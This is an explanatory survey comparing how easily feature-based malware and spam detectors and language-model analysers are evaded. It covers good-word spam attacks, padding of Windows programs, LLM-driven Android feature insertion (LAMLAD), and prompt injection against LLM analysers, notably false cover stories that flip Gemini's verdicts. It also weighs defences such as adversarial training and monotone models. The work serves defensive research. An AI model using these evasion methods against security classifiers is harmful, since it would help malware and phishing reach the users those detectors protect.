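# Are language-model security analysers more or less brittle than feature-based detectors?

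## The two kinds of detector and how brittleness is measured

Malware detection means deciding whether a program will harm the people whose computers run it. Spam and phishing filters make a similar decision about messages. Spam is unwanted bulk mail, while a phishing message poses as a trusted sender to get passwords or money. The oldest malware detectors look for signatures, byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malicious files. Researchers have trained classifiers on measured properties of files since at least 2001, and antivirus products now commonly combine such classifiers with signatures. More recently, VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, has begun using a large language model to summarise code for analysts, and Microsoft has added AI file analysis to Defender.

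Defenders have two kinds of tool. A feature-based detector turns a file or message into a fixed list of measurements and scores them. A language-model analyser reads evidence about the sample and returns a verdict, usually with a written explanation. Either can fail when an attacker changes a sample without changing what it does, and brittleness is the size of that failure. The changes that help an attacker depend on what the detector takes in, so it helps to follow one program through both.

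### A Windows program as measurements

EMBER, the usual reference point for feature-based detection on Windows, is both a dataset and a method for measuring files. Anderson and Roth (2018) print the EMBER record of one unlabelled program that appeared in January 2017. It is a console program of 33,334 bytes with no digital signature. It imports 41 functions from Windows libraries. One of them, GetTickCount, returns the time since Windows started, and both ordinary programs and malware that evades debuggers use it. The file contains 170 runs of printable text, about eight characters long on average, with no web addresses or registry keys.

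An extractor then converts the record into numbers. The 2018 release produced 2,351, and version 2 added 30, for a total of 2,381. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022) gives the size of each group of numbers. PE, short for Portable Executable, is the Windows program format.

| Feature group | Numbers | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | 256 | How often each byte value occurs |
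| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | How byte values and local randomness occur together |
| Strings | 104 | Count, average length and character mix; number of paths, web addresses and registry keys |
| General information | 10 | File size, number of imports and exports, presence of a signature |
| Headers | 62 | Target machine, timestamp, version numbers |
| Sections | 255 | Size and randomness of each part of the file |
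| Imports | 1,280 | Libraries and functions that the program uses |
| Exports | 128 | Functions that it offers to other programs |
| Data directories | 30 | Size and position of tables that Windows needs to load the file |

A program can import any of thousands of functions, but the list must keep its length. Anderson and Roth therefore hash the names. A fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots and each library name to one of 256, and different names may share a slot. The extractor keeps less information about text; it counts strings, measures them and notes how many look like web addresses, but discards the wording. If someone added a paragraph of English to the file, the string count and the mix of characters would shift a little, but the list would not record what the paragraph said.

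Gradient-boosted decision trees take these numbers as input. Each tree applies a short series of threshold tests, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size, and produces a small positive or negative contribution. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined contributions give a score between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth's baseline had 100 trees. At an alarm threshold of 0.871, it detected 93% of malicious test files while flagging fewer than one benign file in a thousand. At a looser threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it detected over 98%. They describe the dataset as relatively easy, since a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had reported it. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) measured 94.48% detection at 1% false positives on newer files, which needed only five detections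 to count as malicious. They used an updated feature set of 2,568 numbers.

Connors and Sarkar also trained trees on one feature group at a time. The byte histogram alone, which records only how often each byte occurs, gave 86.6% accuracy. A detector can evidently do well on statistics that have no direct connection to harm. An attacker can change such statistics without touching the harmful code, which is a reason to suspect that these detectors are brittle.

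The corresponding feature set on Android is Drebin, which records the items an app contains from eight categories. Four come from the app's manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, app components and the system messages it responds to. The other four come from its code: restricted system calls, permissions it actually uses, suspicious system calls and network addresses. According to *Android HIV* (2018), the original classifier detected 94% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, on apps from 2010 to 2012. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found the features still competitive on newer apps. Drebin's classifier is linear, so it gives every item a weight and adds up the weights of the items present. Multiplying an item's weight by its value shows how much that item contributed to the verdict. A feature-based detector can therefore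 be interpretable, although EMBER's trees don't provide such a direct explanation.

### The same program as evidence to read

A language-model analyser starts with the same file and often uses similar parsing tools. An ordinary program has more raw bytes than a model can take in at once, so the tools first build an evidence bundle, a structured text of what they found. The bundle described in *MARS* (Choi, 2026) lists headers, sections, imports, printable strings, possible web addresses and commands, signature details, and matches with YARA rules (patterns that analysts write to recognise malware). It can also include an approximate reconstruction of the source code from the Ghidra decompiler and a record of the program's behaviour during a 60-second monitored run. If a tool fails, the bundle marks its evidence as unavailable so that the failure isn't mistaken for a clean result.

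For the 33,334-byte program, the model would receive the function name GetTickCount and the strings themselves, while the trees receive a slot number for the function and a count of the strings. Choi prompts the model for one of four labels (benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown), a confidence value and a short justification. Choi also tells it not to treat a single suspicious function as proof, and to ignore any instructions in the file's text, since planting them there is a known attack called prompt injection.

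Engineers can set a threshold on the trees' score to get a chosen false-positive rate. The language model's confidence value resembles that score, but the model writes it as part of its answer, and *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) describes such self-reported values as hard to calibrate. The justification needs similar caution because, as Choi points out, a plausible rationale does not prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

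Both kinds of detector can also analyse email. Suppose a message claims that the recipient's account will close tonight unless they confirm a password through a link. A feature-based filter cleans the text, converts it into measurements such as word frequencies, and scores them. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests a conventional filter, including on 88 phishing emails generated by language models. A language-model analyser reads the whole message and can answer that a bank would not request a password this way. Here too, a plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct label, as shown by earlier work cited in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026).

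Most of this is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It is quick and works before any harm occurs, though no static method can be right about every possible program. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and records what it does to files, processes and the network. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), dynamic analysis is limited because sandboxes stop after a fixed time, a single run follows only one path through the program, and some malware recognises the sandbox and delays its harmful actions. Language-model analysers and feature-based detectors can both use static and dynamic evidence.

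### Four uses of a language model

The phrase "LLM-based detection" covers at least four arrangements, and an attack on one may leave another untouched.

A model can produce embeddings without generating any text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place similar code or text close together. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) splits a program into functions, turns each into an embedding of 4,096 numbers and finds its nearest neighbours in a library of known malicious and benign functions. A function's score is the share of its neighbours that are malicious, weighted by similarity. The program's score is the fraction of its functions that pass a threshold. It is not obvious how an instruction hidden in the file could change this verdict, since it is calculated arithmetically, but padding the program with benign code may work. Karbab presents the fraction as resistant to such padding, yet every harmless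 function that gets past the system's filter for standard library code increases the denominator.

Fine-tuning trains the model, or a small classification layer on top of it, on labelled samples, and the output is again a class or a score. *Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models* (2025) applies both fine-tuning and plain prompting to the same models. In *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026), four prompted models produce the training labels. A fine-tuned classifier depends on its training data much as EMBER's trees do, and it learns the errors in the labels.

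A language model can be prompted for a verdict without being trained on malware samples. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model C code decompiled with Ghidra and asks for "True" or "False"; Choi asks for much more. In both cases the model reads text that the attacker may have written, which can contain hidden instructions and false explanations.

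Agents choose which tools to run. MAD-AGENT, one of the systems in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), calls static analysis, a sandbox and threat-intelligence services. Agents that reverse-engineer programs mostly call Ghidra or IDA Pro, according to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026). An agent can look for evidence that a fixed bundle of evidence omits. It can also stop too early, and each tool result gives the attacker another way to feed it text.

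How people use a model can matter more than which model they use. Basciano and colleagues tested decision models, which appeared in September 2026 and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of free text. They scored each system by how reliably it ranked malicious files above benign ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked a single question about the verdict, 13 models (two of them ordinary language models) scored between 0.40 and 0.86. Classifiers trained on the embeddings of nine of these models scored between 0.985 and 0.995. A result from one way of using a model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

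### Brittleness and attack success rate

Brittleness is the loss of detection over a stated set of function-preserving changes, which are edits that keep a program's behaviour or a message's purpose intact. Karbab's formal definition for programs counts a change as valid if every sequence of effects the original can produce, such as memory writes and system calls, has an equivalent in the altered program. The altered program may also do things the original does not.

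Karbab's example is a short loop that combines a stored value with the constant 0x5A, writes the result back, adds one to a counter and repeats until the counter reaches 100. The disguised version inserts an instruction that does nothing, moves the value through a different register and replaces "increment" with "add 1". It also writes 0x5A in decimal, as 90. This produces the same byte in the finished program, so only a detector that reads assembly text could register the change. No comparable test exists for email, because someone has to judge how readers would respond to a reworded phishing message to decide whether it still serves its purpose.

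The usual measure is the attack success rate, which counts only samples that the detector caught before the attack. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, define two versions for analysers with graded labels:

Strict rate = (samples that go from malicious to benign) ÷ (samples labelled malicious before the attack)

Soft rate = (samples that go from malicious to any other label) ÷ (samples labelled malicious before the attack)

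Their own attack adds a false cover story to malicious Windows programs. Before the attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of 50 programs malicious. Afterwards it labelled 30 of those 35 benign, gave one a label between malicious and benign, and still labelled four malicious. The strict rate, which counts only programs relabelled benign, is 30/35, or 85.7%, and the soft rate, which counts any downgrade, is 31/35, or 88.6%. Both rates exclude the 15 programs that Gemini had not labelled malicious before the attack. For a feature-based detector with a single threshold, the two rates are equal, because its only label below malicious is benign.

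Choi and colleagues report a soft rate of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with the same 35 programs as the denominator. This figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the 35 are the programs that Gemini had flagged. Any program that GPT-5.5 Pro rated only suspicious before the attack would also count as a success.

A low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a detector is good. Suppose one detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files but misses 45 of those 90 under attack, while another catches 60 and then misses 12. The attack success rates are 50% and 20%, but the detectors catch almost the same number of files after the attack, 45 and 48. A detector that flagged every file, including harmless ones, would have an attack success rate of zero. Comparisons therefore need the original detection rate and the false-positive rate as well as the attack success rate.

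A language model's verdict can change even without an attack. Choi ran the same 30 Windows programs through Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times, and it gave the same label every time for only 19 of them. Some of the change in verdicts after an attack may therefore be noise, although this noise can partly cancel out across a set of samples. For example, when Choi and colleagues repeated their attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model labelled 29 of the 35 programs benign, compared with 30 the first time.

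### Which changes, which attacker, how many tries

An attack success rate depends on the attacker, and the permitted changes alone can favour one detector. Bytes appended to the end of a program do not affect how it runs. They alter EMBER's histograms but may barely change an evidence bundle. A cover story has more effect on the language model's input, because the model receives the full text while EMBER reduces it to string counts. A fair comparison would run the same edited files through both detectors.

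Knowledge matters as well. Ponte and colleagues built a three-stage detector, OBELISK, which applies signatures, then trees on EMBER features, then a model trained on reports of runtime behaviour. They attacked it from four positions:

- The attacker knows nothing about OBELISK's internals and practises on a surrogate model, a similar detector open to free queries.
- The attacker has extracted OBELISK's signatures and combines them with the surrogate.
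- The attacker has extracted the trees but does not know about the signatures.
- The attacker has both the signatures and the trees.

In every case the attacker adds content from benign programs or pads the file, and an automated search looks for the most effective addition. The search has a query budget of 500. It queries the surrogate or the stolen components because the full pipeline can take several seconds per file. The attacker sends only the finished files to OBELISK. This is a transfer attack, unlike a query-based attack, in which the search gets its feedback from the target.

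Choi and colleagues allow one submission per file and fix the text of the cover story in advance. This attacker is nominally weak, since one who could revise the story after each verdict would do at least as well. However, the one-submission limit does not count trials during development, when they rewrote the explanations after some models had recognised an earlier version as suspicious. Their 85.7% is therefore not directly comparable with a rate from a 500-query search against EMBER's trees.

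### Drift and accident are separate tests

Some tests of robustness involve no attacker. Researchers measure concept drift, the loss of accuracy as real malware changes after a detector's training, by training on older files and testing on newer ones. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files, tested on the following 12, and concluded that EMBER's features withstand a few weeks of drift. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that VirusTotal's antivirus products had all missed at first. The ranking score fell from 0.997 on the main test set to 0.954 on a set containing these files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is a harsher measure when malware is rare, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that second fall comes from the mix of files, because the main test set is half malicious and the other has about 48 benign files for each malicious one. The makers of the 6,315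 files may have tried to evade commercial products, but they could not have targeted this classifier because it did not yet exist.

Accidental change is a separate case. A new compiler setting can rearrange a program's instructions even when nobody is trying to evade detection, and Karbab imitates this by compiling the source code of known malware at several optimisation levels. Fixed edits applied to every sample are closer to this test than to an attack. Choi edits stored evidence bundles in four predetermined ways and writes that the results do not establish robustness against adaptive manipulation. An adaptive attacker keeps only the changes that work against the particular detector, so average performance under random or fixed edits is a poor guide to the worst case. Basciano and colleagues therefore test drift and text planted in a file separately.

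### Three views

Karbab argues that detectors are less brittle when they capture what code means. In this account, classifiers built on surface statistics treat a disguised program as new, whereas a language model's embeddings keep functionally equivalent code close together even when its instructions look different.

Choi and colleagues write that "the same reasoning capability introduces a new attack surface". An analyser that weighs explanations can accept a false one even when all the suspicious evidence is visible, so it needs separate checks on which claims in a file have been verified.

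Ponte and colleagues argue that testing components in isolation can understate security, because an earlier stage may stop a file that would have fooled a later one, and can also overstate it, because an attacker needs only those files that get through every stage. Their pipeline contains no prompted language model. On the third view, which extends their argument to systems that include one, designers can harden both kinds of detector and should judge the pipeline as a whole.

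## How feature-based detectors are evaded and how far they can be hardened

A feature-based detector adds up many small pieces of evidence for and against a sample. An attacker can therefore leave the incriminating pieces in place and add others that count in the sample's favour. Spammers were already doing this when *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well it worked against two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both give every word a weight and block a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. In naive Bayes, the weight reflects how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, on a logarithmic scale, so a word that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight.

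### Good words in a spam message

Suppose a small spam filter gives "prize" a weight of +2.0, "claim" +1.5 and "account" +0.5, and blocks any message that scores more than 2.5. A message with all three words scores 4.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer appends "meeting" (−0.7), "schedule" (−0.6) and "thanks" (−0.4), the score falls to 2.3 and the message reaches the inbox with the same offer of a prize.

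To evade a spam filter, a spammer can add "good words", which the filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek tested ways of finding these words on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set the threshold so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that 10% was spam that users had mislabelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their mail with random words and the filters had learned this. It worked better to choose words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in a public archive of spam. Lowd and Meek estimated that, without sending any test messages, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter by adding 112 such words, and past a maximum entropy filter by adding 149.

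An attacker who can query the filter needs far fewer words. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time towards a spam message until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this barely blocked message, one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. After about 3,100 queries, adding 59 of the words found this way was enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. Against maximum entropy, 20 words were enough after about 4,300 queries. A longer search that also ranked the words cut these numbers to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but took more than 60,000 queries.

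The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied on larger weights and was easier to fool in these active attacks. On a scale where −1 is enough to get the median blocked message past the filter, the word that helped attackers most scored −0.63 for maximum entropy and −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected that reducing the weights further would make the filter less accurate.

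### Content that a program never runs

Malware authors can also change a file's features by adding material that the program never uses. On Windows, they can append bytes to the end of the file, add a section full of text from a harmless program, or list an imported function that the code never calls. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that attack tools also rename sections, change timestamps, strip signatures and compress the whole program.

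EMBER's byte histogram shows why this works. Suppose 40% of the bytes in the 33,334-byte program from the previous section are zeros. If the attacker appends another 33,334 bytes, none of them zero, the share falls to 20%. The program runs as before, but any tree that tests whether the share exceeds, say, 30% now gets the opposite result. Flipping one test has little effect, but an attacker can search automatically for padding that flips many.

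Drebin's linear classifier on Android works like the spam filter, with permissions and system calls in place of words. Neural networks on the same features differ only slightly. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out that the first layer of such a network adds up learned numbers, one set for each feature present. Harmless additions can cancel a malicious feature's contribution to that sum, or accumulate until they outweigh it. They also describe earlier attacks of this type on real files. In one, inserted content cut a PDF malware detector's scores for malicious files from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

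### LAMLAD

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, used language models to choose the additions. In their system, LAMLAD, one model, the manipulator, adds a single feature to the list of Drebin features in a malicious app. A second model, the analyser, is not told about the change. It classifies the new list and explains its verdict. If the verdict is still "malicious", the manipulator uses the explanation to add another feature or replace the one it last added. It never removes an original feature. The loop stops when the analyser's verdict is "benign" or after ten attempts, and the list is sent to the real target only after the loop ends. The attacker knows the feature set and the general training procedure, but does not have the training data or the target's parameters.

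LAMLAD attacked a linear classifier, boosted trees and a neural network, each of which detected about 97% of malware before the attack. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, its success rates were 97.1%, 96.7% and 97.5%, respectively. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, they were between 86% and 91%. Two older methods that used no language model had already reached 80–85% and 91–93% on the same detectors.

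The Gemini pair averaged about three attempts per app. Each attempt is a round with the analyser, which serves as a surrogate, so it requires no query to the target. Before the attack, Gemini and GPT-4o, given passages from Android's documentation, had detected 97–98% of the malware from its feature lists, about as well as the three classifiers. After 20 rounds of the attack, the analyser still classified fewer than 0.8% of the malicious apps as malicious. Evidently, added features can also mislead a language model that is given only Drebin features.

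Lan and Nait-Abdesselam changed lists of features and did not rebuild any apps. For some features the difference is small, since an attacker can declare an extra permission with one line in the manifest. A system call is harder to add because it has to sit in working code, and the surrounding code may add other features, some of which may look suspicious. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues treat attacks on feature lists as a theoretical upper bound. The 97% therefore does not measure how often working malware would get through. However, the weakness does exist in working apps. In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues took code from harmless apps and inserted it into malicious ones. According to Herzog and colleagues, this produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four settings they studied.

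### Retraining on the attacks

The simplest defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked samples to the training data with the correct label. Lowd and Meek tried it on their filters. Before retraining, the attacks got between 63% and nearly all of the previously blocked spam past the filters. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before. This was a mild test, because the spammer kept using word lists made for the old filter. Lowd and Meek said they hoped filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

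Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 200 LAMLAD examples to their training set of about 32,000 apps. The attack's success rate fell by more than 30% on average, and by 40% to 48% for the boosted trees. Whether these figures are percentage points or proportions, the attack still evaded the boosted trees for roughly half of the apps and the other two detectors for more than 60%. The researchers retested the detectors with the same attack and did not report whether retraining increased false alarms.

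Herzog and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker adapts too, on 224,965 Google Play apps in order of upload. Each detector trains on the apps from 2021 and is then updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker has full knowledge of the current detector and disguises every malicious app against it by grafting in up to 100 fragments of harmless code. The grafts were simulated by applying the recorded effects of real fragments to each app's features, without building the modified apps. Some of the disguised apps then enter the next round of training with correct labels. After 30 months, the attacker's success rate was still 100% against Drebin's linear classifier and 81% against boosted trees. Against the three most resistant neural networks it was 20% to 26%, compared with 96% to 100% when the disguised apps were not added to training. Retraining therefore helps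 some models much more than others.

Hardening also depends on correct labels. Košťál and Jureček trained boosted trees that missed 26% of a set of altered malware. When they replaced 0.5% of the training data with altered malware wrongly labelled benign, the trees missed 93%. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Training on correctly labelled altered samples generally made the trees harder to evade.

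### Scores that additions cannot lower

The strongest defence of feature-based detection rests on monotone detectors, whose scores never fall when content is added. The spam filter becomes monotone if it cannot have negative weights. "Meeting", "schedule" and "thanks" then count for zero, and the message scores 4.0 however many ordinary words the spammer appends. Retraining could change the other weights, but padding still could not lower the score.

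Making the filter monotone can also make it block genuine email. A genuine office email about a raffle might contain all six words. The original filter scores it at 2.3 and delivers it. The monotone filter scores it at 4.0, the same as the spam, and blocks it. Raising the threshold would let both through. A filter with only non-negative weights cannot block the spam and deliver the office email, because the office email contains every word of the spam and more. Herzog and colleagues find the same problem in Android apps. When a monotone detector uses only 10,000 selected features, it cannot block 32% of malicious apps without also blocking some harmless app. When it uses every feature, the figure is 3%.

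They built monotone versions of several detectors and compared each with its unconstrained counterpart. The table gives F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores are low compared with older studies because the detectors are tested on up to three years of new apps, only about one app in ten is malicious, and two antivirus detections are enough to label an app malicious. The attacker has complete knowledge of the detector, and the attacked samples are not used for training.

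| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues' network | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets, the monotone network in the last row, turns each feature's name into 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model, so names that first appear after training still carry information. This matters because 85% of the distinct names in the test period were absent from the training year. A small network then converts each feature into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app. The final score is a sum of these values with non-negative weights. If the largest value in one position is 0.9,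 a hundred grafted fragments worth 0.1 each leave it at 0.9. Spam researchers had a related idea much earlier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes filters that split a message into segments to limit the influence of good words.

MalSets' F1 is about a fifth lower than that of its unconstrained version, but on unattacked apps it scores higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors compared. The best of the twelve, a neural network called DRMD, reached an F1 of 43.6. The language-model embedding helps MalSets handle new names, but the protection comes from the constrained arithmetic, since the unconstrained version used the same embedding and lost 96.5% of its detections under attack.

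Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) applied the same constraint to dynamic analysis in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, which scores logs of what a program does while it runs. New log lines can raise the score but never lower it, so malware cannot evade detection by adding harmless actions.

Monotone models do not protect against attackers who remove features. If the spammer writes "pr1ze", the filter no longer matches the word, the score drops from 4.0 to 2.0, and the message passes. Malware authors can also hide suspicious strings or function names, although they have to keep the program working. For PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotone classifiers with neural networks trained against both insertions and deletions. The monotone classifiers had better guarantees against insertions, but the networks held up better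 when the attacker could do either.

### Choosing measurements that are hard to lower

A monotone score is useful only if the measurements cannot fall when an attacker adds content. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, formalise this for a fixed set of edits that the attacker can perform. If no permitted edit lowers any measurement, and the score never falls when measurements rise, then a program above the alarm threshold stays above it after any number of these edits. They also prove a converse, that any detector robust to the permitted edits can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed measurements.

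EMBER's histograms fail the first condition, as the diluted zeros show. Gimenez and colleagues therefore picked 40 measurements that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 detected malware files per model. The table shows the share of files that resisted all eight attacks and the ranking score on unattacked files.

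| Measurements and model | Ranking score | Files that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| EMBER, monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand, monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand, random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| EMBER measurements that no sample attack lowered, random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |

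Monotone trees on the full EMBER measurements were no harder to evade than ordinary trees. With the 40 measurements they were never evaded, and a proof guarantees this if the attacker can make only the edits that Gimenez and colleagues assumed. But their ranking score of 0.762 is too low for most practical uses. The random forest, an ordinary model that averages many decision trees, seems a better trade-off on either reduced set. Its resistance has been shown only by experiment, though, and a longer or different attack might evade it more often.

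For the fifth row, Gimenez and colleagues selected measurements using 1,033 examples of attacked malware, dropping every EMBER measurement that any of those attacks had lowered. ERDALT, their own method, tries to recover some of the discarded information. For example, if an attacker replaces calls to one file-opening function with calls to an equivalent one, the first count falls and the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from the examples and feeds them to a monotone network. Adversarial training on the same examples did about as well, with roughly 95% resistance and no loss of ranking score for boosted trees. The effectiveness of all three methods depends on how closely future attacks resemble the examples.

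### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can be added to an existing type of classifier. It makes many noisy copies of a sample, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided, a small change to the original sample should not reverse it. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to EMBER's 2,381 features. It divided the features into groups of about 50, set some groups to zero in each copy and added random noise to some of the rest.

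The guarantee takes the form of a radius. In their example, 90 of 100 copies receive the label "malicious". Allowing for chance, Giri and colleagues estimate that at least 78% of all possible copies would receive it. They convert this into a distance with the formula

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level, p is the cautious estimate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.78, R is about 0.23. The verdict is then supposed to hold for any change to the measurements whose total length is below 0.23.

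That is a very small distance for a program, because file size is one of EMBER's numbers and, if it is counted in bytes, appending one byte changes it by 1. Giri and colleagues do not describe rescaling the numbers first. The formula may also not apply, because it comes from a method that adds normally distributed noise to every input, whereas Giri and colleagues blank out groups of numbers and disturb only some of the rest.

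The smoothed classifier was as accurate as ordinary boosted trees on unaltered files (99.81% against 99.75%), although it had to classify 50 copies of each file. When 40% of the feature groups were randomly disturbed, it still caught 99.6% of malware, while the ordinary trees caught 87.0%. Giri and colleagues also rewrote real malware with a tool that reorganises code, but the ordinary trees still caught 99.8% of it, so the defence had almost no room to improve on them. These results show tolerance of noise but provide little evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. Monotone models give a more useful guarantee, because it holds however much content an attacker adds.

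### EMBER 2018 as an opponent

Many attack papers report their success against the boosted trees released with the 2018 version of EMBER. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six configurations against two collections of real malware, and kept the best altered version of each file. Of the files that the 2018 model had detected before alteration, 98.4% evaded it in one collection and 92.2% in the other. These figures favour the attacker, because Košťál and Jureček tried several tools on each file and did not check that the altered files still ran.

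Even before the attack, the model detected only 42% of the first collection, while the newer EMBER2024 model detected 98%. The attack tools had a relatively low success rate against EMBER2024. Most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted the altered files well, but some less prominent products did not. Commercial products may also use signatures and other checks, so better feature-based classifiers may not explain all of their resistance.

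Košťál and Jureček trained new boosted trees on the same EMBER measurements, taken from more recent files. The 2018 model missed 93% of the altered files in each collection, while the new trees missed 26% in the first and 73% in the second. The 26% is probably too low, because the tools that altered the files had not targeted the new trees and the first collection contains many near-identical files. Still, part of the 2018 model's weakness clearly comes from its training data.

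Results against EMBER 2018 therefore overstate how brittle feature-based detectors are as a class. If a language-model analyser withstands attack better than this model, that is weak evidence that it is more robust than feature-based detectors in general. But some newer targets are also easy to evade. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier tests of two of their tools, AMG and MalwareTotal. AMG evaded EMBER for 54% of files but commercial products for only 2% on average. MalwareTotal evaded EMBER for 99% of files and two commercial products for 93% and 99%.

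## The case for language models, tested on spam and phishing

When a spammer writes "pr1ze" instead of "prize", a filter that counts words loses a feature, but a person reading the message still sees an offer of a prize. The case for language models rests on this difference. It has three premises:

- Attackers can cheaply change the surface of a message, such as its spelling and wording.
- They cannot cheaply change its purpose. A phishing email that never leads anyone to give up a password is useless to its sender.
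- Language models judge a message by its purpose.

If all three hold, easy changes should get fewer messages past a language model than past a feature-based detector. Spam and phishing are a favourable test of the argument because the evidence is ordinary language, which makes up much of these models' training data.

The premise about surface changes has good support. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that made small character changes to spam emails and cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40%. Language models have since made it easy to rewrite a whole message. The other two premises have weaker support.

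### Misspelled text messages

Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, tested whether language models still recognise spam when its surface changes. They asked six models to label text messages "Spam" or "Ham" (legitimate) without explaining their answers. The main test used 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection spanning 2012 to 2023.

The robustness test used 300 of the spam messages, drawn at random and altered in nine ways. Five of the alterations changed single characters in common spam keywords, for example by adding a space, swapping two letters or writing "0" for "o". A sixth replaced keywords with similar words. The last three were invisible to the recipient: zero-width characters, identical-looking letters from other alphabets, and control codes that make text appear in a different order from how it is stored. Links and phone numbers stayed the same.

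| Model | Spam caught, main test | Legitimate messages flagged, main test | Spam caught, 300 unaltered | Spam caught, nine altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.7–99.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.6% | 0.8% | 89.3% | 81.6–94.9% |
| Mixtral | 92.0% | 16.8% | 95.9% | 96.9–99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 98.4% | 52.6% | 96.9% | 94.9–98.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.4% | 47.6% | 94.9% | 96.4–98.2% |
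| Mistral 7B | 97.4% | 36.6% | 94.9% | 94.9–97.0% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned on spam | 98.2% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 97.4–100% |

None of the changes reduced GPT-4's detection rate. DeepSeek's fell the most, to 81.6% with invisible characters and 86.2% with reordered text, but it rose when the misspellings were visible.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The 300 messages were all spam, so the test did not count false alarms, and Llama 2 70B had flagged more than half of the legitimate messages in the main test. GPT-4 rarely did this, but it missed only about four of the 300 unaltered messages, compared with the 43 or so expected from its main-test rate. Random sampling would almost never produce such a large gap, and Salman and Basta do not explain it.

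Oddly, most models caught more spam after the changes, most likely because strange spelling is itself a sign of spam. That helps the defender, but it means the models were responding partly to surface form. The test did not include legitimate messages with typing errors, which the models might also have flagged.

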